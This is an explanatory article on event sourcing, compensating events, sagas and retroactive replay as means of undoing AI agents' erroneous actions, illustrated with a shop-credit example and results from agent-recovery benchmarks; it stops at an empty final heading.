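# Event sourcing and replayable event logs as a basis for undoing the actions of AI agents

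## How event sourcing rebuilds state from a log

Event sourcing is a way of storing data in which a program records every change to a system, in order, and works out the system's current state from those records. Most programs instead store the latest state and overwrite it whenever something changes, so a customer table holds a customer's current address but not the previous ones.

Event sourcing is older than AI agents, which are programs in which a language model picks actions and other software carries them out. It is useful for agents because they act inside shops, code repositories and company databases, and some of their actions are wrong. A complete record of changes gives the owners of these systems a basis for undoing those actions.

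*In Pursuit of Total Reproducibility* (2025), which explains event sourcing to computational biologists, calls its origins "somewhat unclear". The database designer Greg Young claims in the *Transcript of Greg Young's Talk at Code on the Beach 2014* (2021) to have traced the idea back to Sumeria. Event sourcing resembles book-keeping, where an accountant corrects a wrong entry by adding another and leaving the original in place, and a balance is the sum of all the entries. The programmer Martin Fowler described the technique for software in a draft essay, *Event Sourcing* (2005), and Young gave his first talk on the subject in San Francisco the following year.

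### A shop account in three events

In a hypothetical shop, customers can hold credit, but no account may fall below zero. Staff grant one customer 100 of credit. Later, a staff member tells an AI agent to grant the same customer 50 more. The agent grants 500 instead, and the customer receives an email about the 500, then spends 120.

| Position | Event | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit granted: 100 | 100 |
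| 2 | Credit granted: 500 | 600 |
| 3 | Credit spent: 120 | 480 |

Each row holds an event, a record of something that happened in the system. The program writes it once and never alters it. Microsoft's developer guide chapter *Introducing Event Sourcing* names events in the past tense and in the language of the business. "Seat E23 was booked by Alice" is a better event than a note that a field in the bookings table has a new value.

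A command is a request that the system can accept or refuse. If the system accepts the command "Grant 500", the event "500 granted" follows. Martin Dilger, a consultant, pointed out on Software Engineering Radio in 2026 that whoever sends a command does not yet know whether it will work, because the system checks it against business rules before producing any event.

The event log is the ordered sequence of all events, and the event store is the database that holds it. The store only has to append new events and return the events for one entity in order. The events for one entity, here one customer's account, form a stream, and programs normally rebuild state from one stream at a time. Young assumes an ordinary stream has about 20 events, though he also imagines a stock exchange's order book for Google shares, which might gather five million in a day.

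The customer's request to spend 120 arrives as a command. The program reads the account's stream, computes a balance of 600, checks that 600 − 120 is not below zero, and appends "120 spent". This check can fail when two orders arrive at the same moment. If the customer, who now has 480, sends two orders for 300 at once, two copies of the program could each read 480, accept an order, and together take the account to −120. The usual remedy, included in arc42's reference page *Event sourcing*, is for every append to name the version of the stream that the program read. The store rejects an append if its version is out of date. The program then has to check the second order again, against a balance of 180, and the order fails.

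### State as a fold

The computation itself is short. The program starts from an empty state, takes the first event, computes a new state, takes the second event, and carries on to the end:

```text
state(0) = initial
state(n) = apply(state(n−1), event(n))
```

Here `apply` is a function that takes a state and one event and returns the next state. Functional programmers call this pattern a left fold. The documentation of one software library, mnesis' *Event Sourcing*, writes it in one line: `state = events.fold(initial, apply)`. For the shop, the initial state is 0, and `apply` adds grants and subtracts purchases, so the final state is ((0 + 100) + 500) − 120 = 480.

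The function must be pure, meaning that its result depends only on its two arguments. It must not read a clock, generate a random number or query another system. Fowler gives the example of an exchange rate. If the program looks up the rate while handling an event of 5 December, a rebuild on 20 December will use a different rate and produce a different state. One fix is to store the rate when the program first handles the event, so that every later rebuild uses the same one.

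The shop's rule about zero belongs to a second function, not to this formula. The decider pattern, which the documentation of the library waku credits to Jérémie Chassaing, calls that function decide. It takes a command and the current state and returns a list of events, which may be empty. In a sample counter for Equinox, another such library, a request to lower a counter already at zero produces no events. The pattern's name for apply is evolve, which takes a state and an event and returns a state.

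`apply` computes the balance without checking the rules, which is the job of `decide`. Given events that the rules would have blocked, `apply` will return a negative balance without raising an error. The check in `decide` would not have caught the agent's mistake, because a grant of 500 leaves the account well above zero. The agent made the mistake earlier, when it turned an instruction to grant 50 into a command to grant 500. The log contains the original 50 only if the shop's developers chose to store it.

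A balance is one projection of the log, a view that the program computes from events and can throw away and rebuild. The same events can produce other projections, such as the total that the agent has ever granted. Young rests much of his case on projections that nobody thought of at the start. Suppose a manager asks how often customers remove an item from the cart within five minutes of paying and then buy it later. A shop that stores only final carts would have to start collecting that data now, while a shop that stores events can write a new projection, run it from the first event, and get the answer for every year of its history. Young also claims that no other model avoids losing information. This is an overstatement, because event sourcing loses whatever the developers leave out of the events, including the 50.

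Replaying a long log from the beginning takes time, so programs often save a snapshot of the state at one position and replay only the events after it.

### Rebuild, temporal query, event replay

Fowler named three things a program can do once it can compute its state from its log. In a complete rebuild, the shop deletes its stored balances and recomputes them from an empty start, which gives 480. A temporal query computes the state at an earlier point, so applying only the events up to position 1 gives 100, the balance before the agent acted. Event replay, in Fowler's sense, corrects a past event that turns out to be wrong. The program replaces it with the right event and recomputes everything after it, which gives 100 + 50 − 120 = 30.

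Fowler's term "replay" has caused some confusion, since developers also use it for rebuilding state from unaltered events. The wider sense, any computation of state from recorded events, is more useful. "Retroactive correction" is a clearer name for what Fowler meant.

In *Focusing on Events* (2006), Fowler gives each event two times, when it occurred and when the system noticed it. A query about past state can return different results depending on which time it uses. If staff promise a customer credit by telephone on Monday and enter it on Friday, Wednesday's balance includes the credit under the first time but not the second. Someone investigating an agent's decision usually wants the second, because the agent could act only on what the system held at that moment.

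When Fowler wrote, version control systems, which programmers use to keep every past version of their code, constantly ran temporal queries. One of them, Subversion, did complete rebuilds when its users moved a repository. Fowler knew of no version control system that did event replay.

All three require that an event initiate every change to the state. Suppose a support engineer notices the 480, opens the database and types 30 over it. The customer's page now shows a sensible figure, but the log has no event for the correction, so it still adds up to 480 and the next rebuild will bring that figure back. An agent with direct write access to the same table can cause the same problem, and the shop may not find out until somebody runs a rebuild.

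### Why an audit log is not enough

Event sourcing computes state from its log, whereas an audit log records changes but plays no part in producing the state. A program with an audit log might update an account balance in a table and separately log the change. A bug or crash can let one write succeed without the other. Deleting the audit log would leave every balance unchanged. With event sourcing, the program can rebuild a deleted balance table by replaying the log, though this takes time.

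Fowler calls the history alone a small gain, since an ordinary log file would also provide it. Paweł Wilkosz, quoted in Microsoft's chapter, says the main benefit is that the transactional data and the audit data "are the same data", so they cannot become inconsistent.

Young asked his audience who had an audit log, and then who could prove that it was correct. Event sourcing makes part of that proof possible. The shop can compute every balance from the log and compare the results with the balances on display, and arc42 recommends doing this kind of rebuild regularly, starting from the first event. A match shows that the log accounts for the state, but not that the events should have happened, so the shop's log passes this check even with the 500 in it.

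Writers differ on whether the event log or the database's current state is the official record. Fowler allows the current state to be the system of record, with events kept for audit and special processing, as long as events still initiate every change. Microsoft's chapter calls the event stream the only source of truth. For undo, this choice matters less than whether the log and the state agree. If they do, the log can be used, but confirming that requires comparing them.

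Agents tend to come with the weaker kind of record. According to *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), developers usually start with a chat loop, add tools and then rules, and attach logging at the end as a by-product. Nakajima's own runtime (the software that keeps an agent going), ActiveGraph, reverses this order by computing the agent's entire working state from a log of events. That log covers the agent, while the shop's log covers the shop's accounts, and a developer can have either log without the other.

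### Tool calls, replay and re-execution

An agent reaches the shop's accounts through a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the steps for Claude models. An application's developers specify the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model outputs a structured request for one of those operations. The developers' or Anthropic's code, not the model, runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, where it can inform the next request. Model Context Protocol is a shared standard for connecting models to outside software. The *Tools* section of its specification (2026) lists database queries and calls to other programs as typical uses of tools.

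In the shop, the agent outputs only a short text instruction to credit this account with 500. Event sourcing calls this a command, and it has not yet changed the account. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) applies this separation between commands and changes to software development. Agents may emit only intentions in a fixed format, and an ordinary deterministic program checks each one against a contract, applies the file changes and appends the events. If an intention breaks the contract, the program records the rejection. The program rejected nothing in the two trial projects, which had 49 and 86 events, so the trials provide little evidence of how well rejection works. This kind of check would have passed the 500 anyway, because it is a well-formed amount.

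Once the event is in the log, a program can either replay the history or re-execute it. A replay reads the recorded events and computes the state from them. At position 2, for example, it reads the number 500 and adds it. Replay uses only the apply function, not decide, so no model runs and no decision is made again. Re-execution runs the code or the agent again from an earlier point, and makes the decisions and outside calls again. If the shop gives the agent the same instruction a second time, the agent may grant 50, grant 500 again, or ask a question, and the customer may receive a second email.

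With conventional software, the difference is easy to overlook because the decision code tends to give the same answer twice. Young relied on this consistency to test his software. Every week, he re-executed every command his system had ever processed on the new version and compared the resulting log with the previous week's. Any unexpected difference pointed to a change in the code. If a language model makes the decisions, the two logs may differ even when the code hasn't changed.

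Nakajima deals with this by storing every model response in the log under a hash, a short fingerprint that the runtime computes from the full request. During a replay, the runtime looks up the fingerprint and returns the stored response instead of calling the model again. The guarantee covers only a log that already exists, and Nakajima writes that it is "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible". *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in an agent runtime from Amazon. Small programs determine what to do with each message that reaches an agent, the runtime records each decision, and a replay reads the recorded decision instead of running the program again.

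A replay can easily become a re-execution by accident. When a developer edits a prompt, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. ActiveGraph then makes a live call by default, so the run is a re-execution from that request onwards.

### What undo can mean

Published guidance seems to conflict on how to undo a change in an event-sourced system. Microsoft's *Event sourcing*, a page on the pattern for software architects, gives only one way, which is to add a compensating event, a new event that offsets the effect of an earlier one. Fowler also offers event replay. AWS's *Event sourcing pattern* lists inserting, changing or deleting events during a replay, to find out what state would have resulted, as one use of the technique. Much of the conflict comes from the word "undo", because "undo the agent's grant" can mean three different results.

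Undoing an action can mean returning to an earlier state. The shop resets the balance to 100, its value just before the agent acted. This reverses the agent's mistake and everything that came after it, including a valid purchase, so the customer keeps the goods and gets the 120 back.

Undoing a mistake can mean offsetting it. The shop leaves all three events in place and appends a fourth that subtracts the excess 450, which lowers the balance from 480 to 30. Anyone who reads the log later sees the wrong grant, the purchase that followed and the correction, in that order. The log still shows that the customer had too much credit between the second event and the fourth.

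It can also mean the state that would have existed without the mistake, which is what a retroactive correction computes. The shop then has to decide what the agent would have done instead. If the agent had granted 50 as instructed, the balance would be 100 + 50 − 120 = 30, the same as before, because the account only adds and subtracts. If the agent had granted nothing, the sum would be 100 − 120 = −20. The function apply returns that number, but the shop's rule forbids it, and the program would have refused the purchase without the grant. The customer also chose to spend 120 after reading about a gift of 500, and might have bought something else, or nothing, after reading about a gift of 50.

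In all three cases the email is still in the customer's inbox. The agent's operators can rewind its conversation to the moment before the instruction arrived, but the account will still stand at 480.

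## Undoing by adding a compensating event

In "Whoops, I Did It Again," a chapter of his Leanpub book on versioning, Young explains two kinds of correction using the example of an accountant who transfers $10,000 from Account A to Account B instead of $1,000. An event-sourced program can make either correction by appending events.

A partial reversal is a single entry that moves the excess $9,000 back from B to A, with a note that it corrects entry 13. A full reversal takes two entries. The first moves the whole $10,000 back and refers to entry 13 as the one it reverses, and the second transfers the $1,000 that the accountant meant to transfer at the start. (Young's table gives this last amount as $9,000, but that is a misprint.)

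Correcting an entry by the difference leaves the same balances as reversing it in full and posting the right amount. Young writes that accountants generally prefer the full reversal because it shows a later reader what the first entry should have been. With a correction for the difference, the reader has to subtract to find the intended amount. This is easy if the wrong entry was $10,000 and the correction $9,000, but harder if they were $6,984.82 and $4,119.14, which gives $2,865.68. It is harder still when the transaction spans six accounts.

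In the shop, the wrong grant is event 2 and the balance stands at 480. The two corrections look like this:

| Position | Partial reversal | Balance | Full reversal | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Credit reduced: 450 (corrects 2) | 30 | Grant reversed: 500 (reverses 2) | −20 |
| 5 | | | Credit granted: 50 | 30 |

The full reversal temporarily takes the balance to −20, which the shop's rule forbids. If the program handles the two events as separate commands, `decide` rejects the first. If staff bypass the rule for that one event, the program rejects an order that arrives between the two because the balance is −20, although the customer should have 30 to spend. Granting the 50 first doesn't solve the problem either, because it raises the balance to 530, and the customer could spend all of it before the reversal arrives.

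The program should therefore treat the correction as one command that produces both events, check the rule against the final 30, and append the two events in a single write. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a 1990 paper by Korth, Eliezer Levy and Abraham Silberschatz, made this a general requirement for databases, where other transactions must never read a partly compensated state.

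### When the customer has already spent the credit

If the customer had spent 400 instead of 120, the balance before the correction would be 200. A partial reversal of 450 and a full reversal (200 − 500 + 50) would both leave a balance of −250.

Someone at the shop must now decide who bears the loss. The shop could make an exception to its rule, let the account go negative and recover the 250 from the customer's future credit, but the customer might reasonably object, having spent the money after the shop's own email announced it. Or the shop could take back the remaining 200 and write off the 250. The log should record this decision as a separate event so that later readers can see why the shop recovered only 200 of the 450 that the agent granted in error.

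*Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) overlooks this case. It states that the compensation for an increment is a decrement and that "it will always succeed". That is true only if nobody has used the added amount in the meantime, or if the account may fall below zero. The opposite correction, giving back an amount the program wrongly deducted, is safe under the shop's rule because adding to a balance cannot make it negative.

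Korth calls the customer's purchase a dependent transaction, because it read a balance that the faulty transaction had produced. A database that undid the grant in the traditional way would have to abort the purchase too, then anything that depended on the purchase, in a cascade. Compensation leaves dependent transactions in place, and Korth accepts that the final state may therefore differ from the one that would have existed without the mistake. With the correct grant of 50, the account would have held 150 and the program would have refused the purchase of 400, but that purchase still stands after compensation.

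Korth gives the example of a customer who returns goods. The original sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The store's policy determines whether to cancel the order, whether to remove the customer from the list, and whether to give a refund or store credit. A program can find the sale's consequences if it has recorded them, but it can't work out the right response from the sale alone.

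### Actions with no natural opposite

Ledgers are easy to correct because every credit has a matching debit. Many domains have actions that no other action reverses. Young gives the example of a system that records "TruckLeft" when somebody scans a truck at a gate, but has no event for scanning the wrong truck. Recording that the wrongly scanned truck arrived would be false, because it never left.

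A compensating event can mislead even when it is a real opposite of the original. Kleanthous gives an example in *Event immutability and dealing with change*, where a bug makes a bank's program read a £10.00 deposit as £1,000. A withdrawal of £990 restores the balance, but the history now contains a withdrawal that no customer made, and only the metadata (the data stored alongside an event about its origin) shows what it was for. The shop would have the same problem if staff corrected the grant with "Credit spent: 450", because the sales report would be wrong by 450 even though the balance was right.

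Sometimes the correct compensating event depends on what happened after the original event. Stonebraker and colleagues mention a 10% raise followed by a $5 raise. Suppose the employee earned $1,000 a week, so the first raise brought pay to $1,100 and the second to $1,105. Undoing only the first raise should leave $1,005. Subtracting the $100 it added gives that result, but dividing by 1.1 gives $1,004.55, which takes away part of the second raise. The correction is easier to compute if the event stores the dollar amount as well as the percentage.

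Young describes ways to supply a compensating event when none exists. Developers can design one in advance by asking, for each action, what happens if somebody makes a mistake. This takes time, but he thinks the question often leads to a better understanding of the business. Developers can also invent an event when they need it and write it into the stream by hand. They first have to update every program that reads the stream to understand the new event, which becomes impractical as the number of programs grows.

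The third way is a general event called "Cancelled", which contains either a link to the original event or a copy of its contents:

```text
Cancelled {
  event: '54@mystream'
}
```

The Cancelled event type lets every developer who reads the log know that any event may later turn out to be void, but it doesn't define how each projection should handle the cancellation. The shop's balance projection would have to look up the cancelled grant and subtract 500, while a projection of trucks on the site would have to put the truck back. A balance projection without code for Cancelled would keep counting the 500.

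Some corrections need more than one event. Kleanthous expects bank staff to already have a procedure for correcting a loan wrongly marked as fully repaid, and advises developers to ask about it and build it into the program. In Young's trading example, cancelling one trade changes all later profit figures, so the program has to recompute them.

### Finding the events that need correcting

An agent that misreads one instruction may have misread others, so compensating for its errors requires a list of the affected accounts. Young advises against searching for them with the program's ordinary business objects, because these usually hold only the data their rules require. For example, the customer object may not include the state needed to find Florida customers who paid the wrong sales tax. He recommends writing a temporary projection for the search, using it to simulate the correction, and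 deleting it afterwards.

*Fixing bugs in Event Sourcing is hard, for real?* (Dudycz, 2026) uses a hypothetical hotel system to show how much this search depends on what the developers stored. The city's tourist tax will rise from 4.50 to 7.00 per person per night on 1 April. On 12 March the developers deploy code that looks up the rate once per booking, by check-out date, so it charges the April rate for March nights when a guest checks out in April. They fix the code on 19 March and then have to repair the affected bookings.

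In the first version of the story, the hotel stores only the current state. The developers write a migration, a script that changes stored data in bulk, to recalculate every booking that changed during the faulty week. It matches 1,240 rows, but the faulty code had priced only about 900 of them. The other 340 had correct totals and matched only because somebody had changed a room or added a note that week.

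The script also uses the hotel's current room rates, which had gone up on 15 March. One booking, for two guests over seven nights, came out like this:

| | Before the migration | After it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 1,260 | 1,435 | 1,260 |
| Breakfast | 168 | 168 | 168 |
| Tourist tax | 98 | 73 | 73 |
| Total | 1,526 | 1,676 | 1,501 |

The migration corrected the tax but also raised the room price from 180 to 205 a night, as it did for roughly 400 bookings made before the rates changed. To restore the prices, the developers need each booking's original date and total. But the migration has overwritten the totals and reset the "last updated" field, the only clue to the dates, on all 1,240 rows, so they reconstruct the dates from old confirmation emails.

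In the second version, the hotel stores events. The booking's stream still contains the agreed rate of 180 and the tax charged for each night, so the developers can compute the right tax without guessing (five March nights at 9 and two April nights at 14). Each event's metadata also includes a build identifier for the exact version of the code that produced it. A query for price events from the faulty build returns 900 events and leaves out the 340 other bookings. The developers then append a correction to each affected stream. If the correction has a bug, they can compute the next one from the same original inputs.

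Dudycz's query selects events by build identifier, so it returns everything the build produced, right or wrong. This build would have priced a stay entirely within March correctly. The number of events may also differ from the number of bookings, because the booking with breakfast has two price events from the same week. The query narrows the search, but finding the actual errors requires a recalculation.

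A correct recalculation can still overwrite a change that staff made on purpose. Another guest in the example noticed the overcharge and phoned the hotel on 15 March. Anna, a member of staff, corrected the tax and took 5% off the rooms as a goodwill gesture, which brought the total from 896 to 839. The pricing rules alone give 881. A bulk correction that applied them without checking for Anna's change would cancel her discount and send the guest a third price.

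Dudycz's script therefore skips any stream in which somebody corrected the price after the faulty event, and puts it on a list for a person to check. A safer version would skip a stream if any later event affects the price, but staff would then have more streams to check, including the booking with breakfast.

He also suggests making the correction an ordinary command, with permissions and a required reason, so that Anna and the bulk script both go through the same checks. The shop could do the same for credit, and an agent could then request a correction without write access to the log.

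### What to record about an agent

A build identifier is not enough to trace an agent's mistakes, because its behaviour also depends on the model and on the text that the model receives. The shop's event 2 could carry metadata like this:

```text
event:   Credit granted: 500
run:     r-2291
model:   exact version of the model
prompt:  fingerprint of the instructions and tool descriptions
cause:   staff instruction 8812, "grant 50"
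```

Staff can search the run field for everything else the agent did in the same session, the model version for every action since an upgrade, and the prompt fingerprint for every action since somebody edited the agent's instructions. The cause field serves the same purpose as Dudycz's causation identifier, which links each event to the command that caused it. For the shop, it also records the 50, which staff need to calculate the 450 to take back.

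The hotel's bug always produced the same wrong tax for the same booking, but an agent with the same model and prompt might carry out 99 instructions correctly and misread the next one. The shop can therefore search by model version to find the grants, but it has to check each one against its instruction, because reversing all of them would take credit away from customers who were owed it.

### Why developers avoid editing stored events

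The shop could also change the 500 at position 2 in its event store to 50. The next rebuild would produce 30, without extra events or an intermediate value of −20.

Editing a stored event causes problems for everyone who has already read it. In the Leanpub chapter, Young asks how a data warehouse, a separate database that combines figures from several services, would learn of the edit. The warehouse would keep its 500. He also asks what happens if the person making the edit selects the wrong customers, or if the owner decides six months later that the mistake was serious and wants to know whom it affected. Auditors also worry that anyone with enough access to fix the 500 can hide something else.

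Appending a correction avoids these problems. Kleanthous points out that the same new event can both correct the balance and trigger corrections in other programs.

A common objection is that an edit is simpler. Young concedes that mistakes can take more work to fix in an event-sourced system than in a conventional database, where one update statement can be enough. Kleanthous says the effort is similar or smaller, since a correction takes one or two new events while an update might touch many rows in several tables. That comparison leaves out the work of designing the corrective events and changing other programs to handle them. This is little work for credit and debit, but it could be a lot for the truck at the gate.

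Dudycz would leave a mistake in the log, despite others' objection that this preserves it forever, because the wrong price was real. The guest saw it, and it may have reached an invoice and a tax report. If the log held only the corrected price, staff could not tell from it why the guest called. Likewise, the shop's customer has an email about 500 of credit, and if someone has edited the log to 50, staff cannot tell whether the customer is right. If a regulator needs a clean history, Dudycz would copy the events into a new stream, transform them on the way, and keep the original.

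Kleanthous also advises against deleting a single faulty event, and against adding the right event without reversing the wrong one. In the shop, the second shortcut would raise the balance from 480 to 530. It appears to work for data such as an address, where the latest value replaces the earlier one.

Privacy law is a stronger objection, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can require a company to remove personal data. Young offers several ways to comply. A company can keep private and public data in separate streams, delete the private stream, and add an event that signals other programs to delete their copies. If the log's storage doesn't allow deletion, the company can encrypt personal data from the start and later destroy the key, which he says many regulations allow.

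Young considers it safe to delete a whole stream or remove events from its beginning, but unsafe to delete or edit an event in the middle. His example is a failed import of 27 gigabytes of events into a new database. The company can delete the database and start again unless some rule requires it to keep the events. A company could treat the output of an agent's test run the same way, provided that no other program had acted on that output.

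Deleting an event from the middle of the log can invalidate later events. In the shop's account, deleting event 2 would leave too little credit to cover the purchase of 120. The shop can remove events from the beginning, but it must first save the balance after the last removed event, or the remaining events will no longer add up to the current balance.

### Sagas and tool calls

A shop can append corrections to its own log but not to an airline's. When an agent has booked a flight through a tool, compensation means sending the airline a cancellation request.

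The usual model for undoing by compensation is the saga, which *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed for databases. A long transaction can delay shorter ones by holding data they need. A saga splits the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones so that other work can proceed between them. The database guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions amend the effects of those that did. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't get a car, compensating transactions cancel the hotel and the flight.

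The alternative to a saga is to keep one database transaction open until the last step succeeds. Stonebraker and colleagues compared the two on a simulated checkout for a bicycle shop. With a single worker placing orders, the open transaction completed 43.7 orders a second and the saga 24.0, because the saga had to commit four times per order. The saga was faster when 20 workers competed for popular bicycles and each payment took an extra second. It completed 15.9 orders a second, while the open transaction completed 2.0 and had 42.5% of its attempts aborted. Agents often wait for AI models and outside services, so their work resembles the second test more than the first.

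Sagas work best when developers know the steps in advance. Stonebraker and colleagues say that any irreversible step, such as dispensing cash, must come last. In the shop, this would mean sending the email only after every check on the grant had passed. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so developers cannot put them in a safe order or write recovery code for that sequence beforehand.

### Robust Agent Compensation

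In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with a software layer around an existing agent. RAC intercepts every tool call and records it in a persistent log with its inputs and result. If a call fails, RAC first retries it, unless the error looks permanent. It then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC reads the log and runs a compensating call for each completed call, in reverse order. Finally, it updates the agent's context with an account of what happened, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

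To compensate for `book_flight`, RAC must call `cancel_flight` with the confirmation number from the booking. It first checks the settings supplied by the application's developers for the compensating tool and the inputs it requires. If the settings don't specify them, RAC looks in the tool's Model Context Protocol description for an annotation that Perera and colleagues propose adding to the standard. If there is no annotation either, it queries a language model.

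When RAC finds no compensating call for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error would interfere with harmless tools, such as a print command, that don't need to be undone. The default is dangerous for undo because the actions with no compensating call include the ones that most need a person's attention. For example, RAC would skip a tool that sends email just as it would skip one that prints a line of text.

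RAC also has to be triggered, either by a tool error or by a problem that a model detects using prompts written by the developers. The agent's grant of 500 produced no error, so RAC would respond only if the model detected the grant as a problem.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on two existing benchmarks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and three runs per problem. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks. An agent without RAC managed 82%, 90% and 45%. These figures also count a task as a success if the agent declines it and leaves no side effects. SagaLLM, in which a model plans the steps and their compensations in advance, scored 97%, 98% and 100%, but it completed only 2% of the telecom tasks, while RAC completed 99%.

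The planning problems from REALM-Bench were a less informative test of compensation, because both the ordinary agent and RAC solved all five that the team selected in every run. SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per problem, while RAC used between 9,000 and 33,000. These results are uncertain, because Perera and colleagues report three successes out of three for RAC on one problem, but one out of three in a later table for the same model.

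They then added three problems with failures that the agent's instructions did not mention:

| Problem | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

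The flight problem is the closest to undo, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. When Perera and colleagues repeated the tests with a more capable model, GPT-5.4, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs of the flight problem. On the other two problems, the agent with recovery instructions now did as well as RAC. The team attributes the drop on the flight problem to hallucination. In these runs, RAC relied on the language model to find the compensating calls. The team reports no result on the flight problem for RAC with calls that developers had specified in advance, the setting where its log should help most.

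### Lost replies and duplicate actions

RAC's log records what the agent's side observed, which may differ from what the external service did. For example, a payment service might charge a customer and then lose its connection before it can reply. The agent's request then times out, and if the agent tries again, the customer may be charged twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents handle this. Despite its name, it tests recovery from faults, not the undoing of completed actions. In the main study, two small Llama models attempted 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's structure. Each of the 2,880 trials had two runs from the same starting point, one without a fault and one in which the server made a change but its reply was lost.

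Without faults, the agents completed 83.54% of the trials. Among those, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.72% of the time, where recovery meant finishing the task with every required change made exactly once. The result depended on the recovery method, which the team tested in 960 trials each:

| Method | Recovered, where the agent could do the task | Trials with duplicate changes |
|---|---|---|
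| Retry after any error | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Keep a local journal of calls, then retry | 43.89% | 51.67% |
| Send an idempotency key with each call | 53.49% | 45.42% |

The journal hardly helped. It could show that the agent had sent a request, but the test provided no way to check whether the server had carried it out, and no list of compensating calls. Only three of the 12 services checked idempotency keys, which are identifiers that let the receiver recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. For subscription renewals, where the keys were checked, recovery rose from 40% to 100%.

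Newer models still made duplicate changes with simple retries: Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65.62% of trials and GLM-5.2 in 51.25%. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services check the keys, the two models together recovered in 97.24% of the trials they could complete without a fault, with no duplicates.

Simple retries by these two models also recovered more often when the fault occurred before the server had changed anything (78.44% of the time) than when it occurred after the change (21.48%). On four workflows where the fault occurred halfway through a change, all three methods in the table failed every time. Checking the server's state before retrying led to recovery in one of the four, a cloud deployment. In another, the check could not remove a lock file left behind by Git, a version control system.

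Sah and colleagues left sagas out of the comparison and did not test faults during compensation. The reply to a compensating call can get lost like any other. Suppose the shop's customer has 1,480 in credit instead of 480, an agent requests the 450 reduction, and the reply never arrives. If the agent tries again, the shop deducts 900 in total, and the rule about zero does not stop it. If each reduction included a reference to event 2, like the accountant's reference to entry 13, `decide` could refuse the second one.

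## Replaying the log without the faulty event

A compensating event corrects a mistake, but by then the mistake may have led to others. *Retroactive Data Structures* (Demaine, Iacono and Langerman, 2007) describes a customer with two charge cards from the same company who pays the wrong one. Customer service moves the payment to the right card. The next month, the company charges a late fee. Customer service removes the fee, and a month later the bill includes interest on it, so the customer has to call a third time. A retroactive correction would recompute both accounts as if the payment had gone to the right card from the start, so there would be no fee or interest to remove.

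In *Retroactive Event*, a companion to his essay on event sourcing, Fowler explains how an event-sourced program can do this. He calls the live state, which contains the mistake, the incorrect reality. The correct branch is the state the program would have computed from the right events. The corrected reality is the state the system ends up with, which usually equals the correct branch. In the shop, the incorrect reality is a balance of 480 and the correct branch is a balance of 30. If the shop lets the customer keep some of the extra credit, the corrected reality will be a balance higher than 30.

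The correct branch and the incorrect reality share a history up to the branch point, the position just before the faulty event. If event k is wrong and event′(k) is the right version, the program computes:

```text
branch point   = state(k−1)
correct branch = [event′(k), event(k+1), …, event(n)].fold(branch point, apply)
```

If event k should never have happened, the program leaves out event′(k). If an event arrived late, the program inserts it at the branch point and keeps all the other events. A correction can also change an event's date. If the log records a ship arriving on 1 April but it arrived on 1 March, the branch point lies before 1 March.

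The program can do all this without deleting anything. It appends a replacement event that refers to the old event and contains the new one:

| Position | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Credit granted: 100 |
| 2 | Credit granted: 500 |
| 3 | Credit spent: 120 |
| 4 | Event 2 replaced by "Credit granted: 50" |

The program computes the current balance by collecting the replacements and then replaying the log with the 50 in place of the 500. To find the balance the agent could see just after it made the grant, the program ignores the later replacement and gets 600.

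### Reaching the branch point

A program can reach the branch point by rebuilding or rewinding. To rebuild, it loads the last snapshot from before the mistake, since later ones contain the mistake, and then applies events up to the branch point. To rewind, it starts from the live state and reverses events one at a time, beginning with the latest.

Rewinding works only if the events are reversible. *Event Sourcing* compares two ways of recording the same deposit. A program can reverse "add $10 to Martin's account" by subtracting $10, but it can't reverse "set Martin's account to $110" because that event doesn't contain the earlier balance. Developers can fix this by having the program store the old value, or the difference, when it first processes the event.

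Even with the old value stored, the program has to reverse events starting with the latest. Suppose an account holds 100, one event sets it to 110, and the next adds 5. Restoring the stored 100 straight away would lose the 5. The program must subtract the 5, restore the 100, make its correction, and then add the 5 again.

Events that set a value can also prevent a correction from having any effect. If the shop had stored event 3 as "Balance set to 480", the replay would still end at 480 after replacing the 500 with 50.

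Fowler points out that a program never strictly needs to reverse events, because it can get the same result by replaying the log forward from a snapshot. Reversal is faster when the mistake is recent and the last snapshot is old.

### Cutting, removing and replacing

The shop could change its account's history in three ways:

| Change | Calculation | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the log before event 2 | 100 | 100 |
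| Remove event 2 | 100 − 120 | −20 |
| Replace 500 with 50 | 100 + 50 − 120 | 30 |

Cutting only this customer's stream loses one purchase, but cutting the shop's whole log would lose every other customer's later purchases as well.

Replaying the log without event 2 produces a balance that the shop's rule forbids. The program can catch this by checking the rule after every replayed event. It would then stop at event 3 and report that this purchase could not have happened in the new history.

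Replacing the faulty event gives the same balance as adding the compensating event of 450. If the customer spent 400, both methods leave the balance at −250.

The shop also has to avoid correcting the mistake twice. If staff have already appended "Credit reduced: 450" and someone then replaces event 2, the balance becomes 100 + 50 − 120 − 450 = −420. The replay must also leave out the compensating event, which it can find only if that event refers to the one it corrects.

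### Stored rules and stored results

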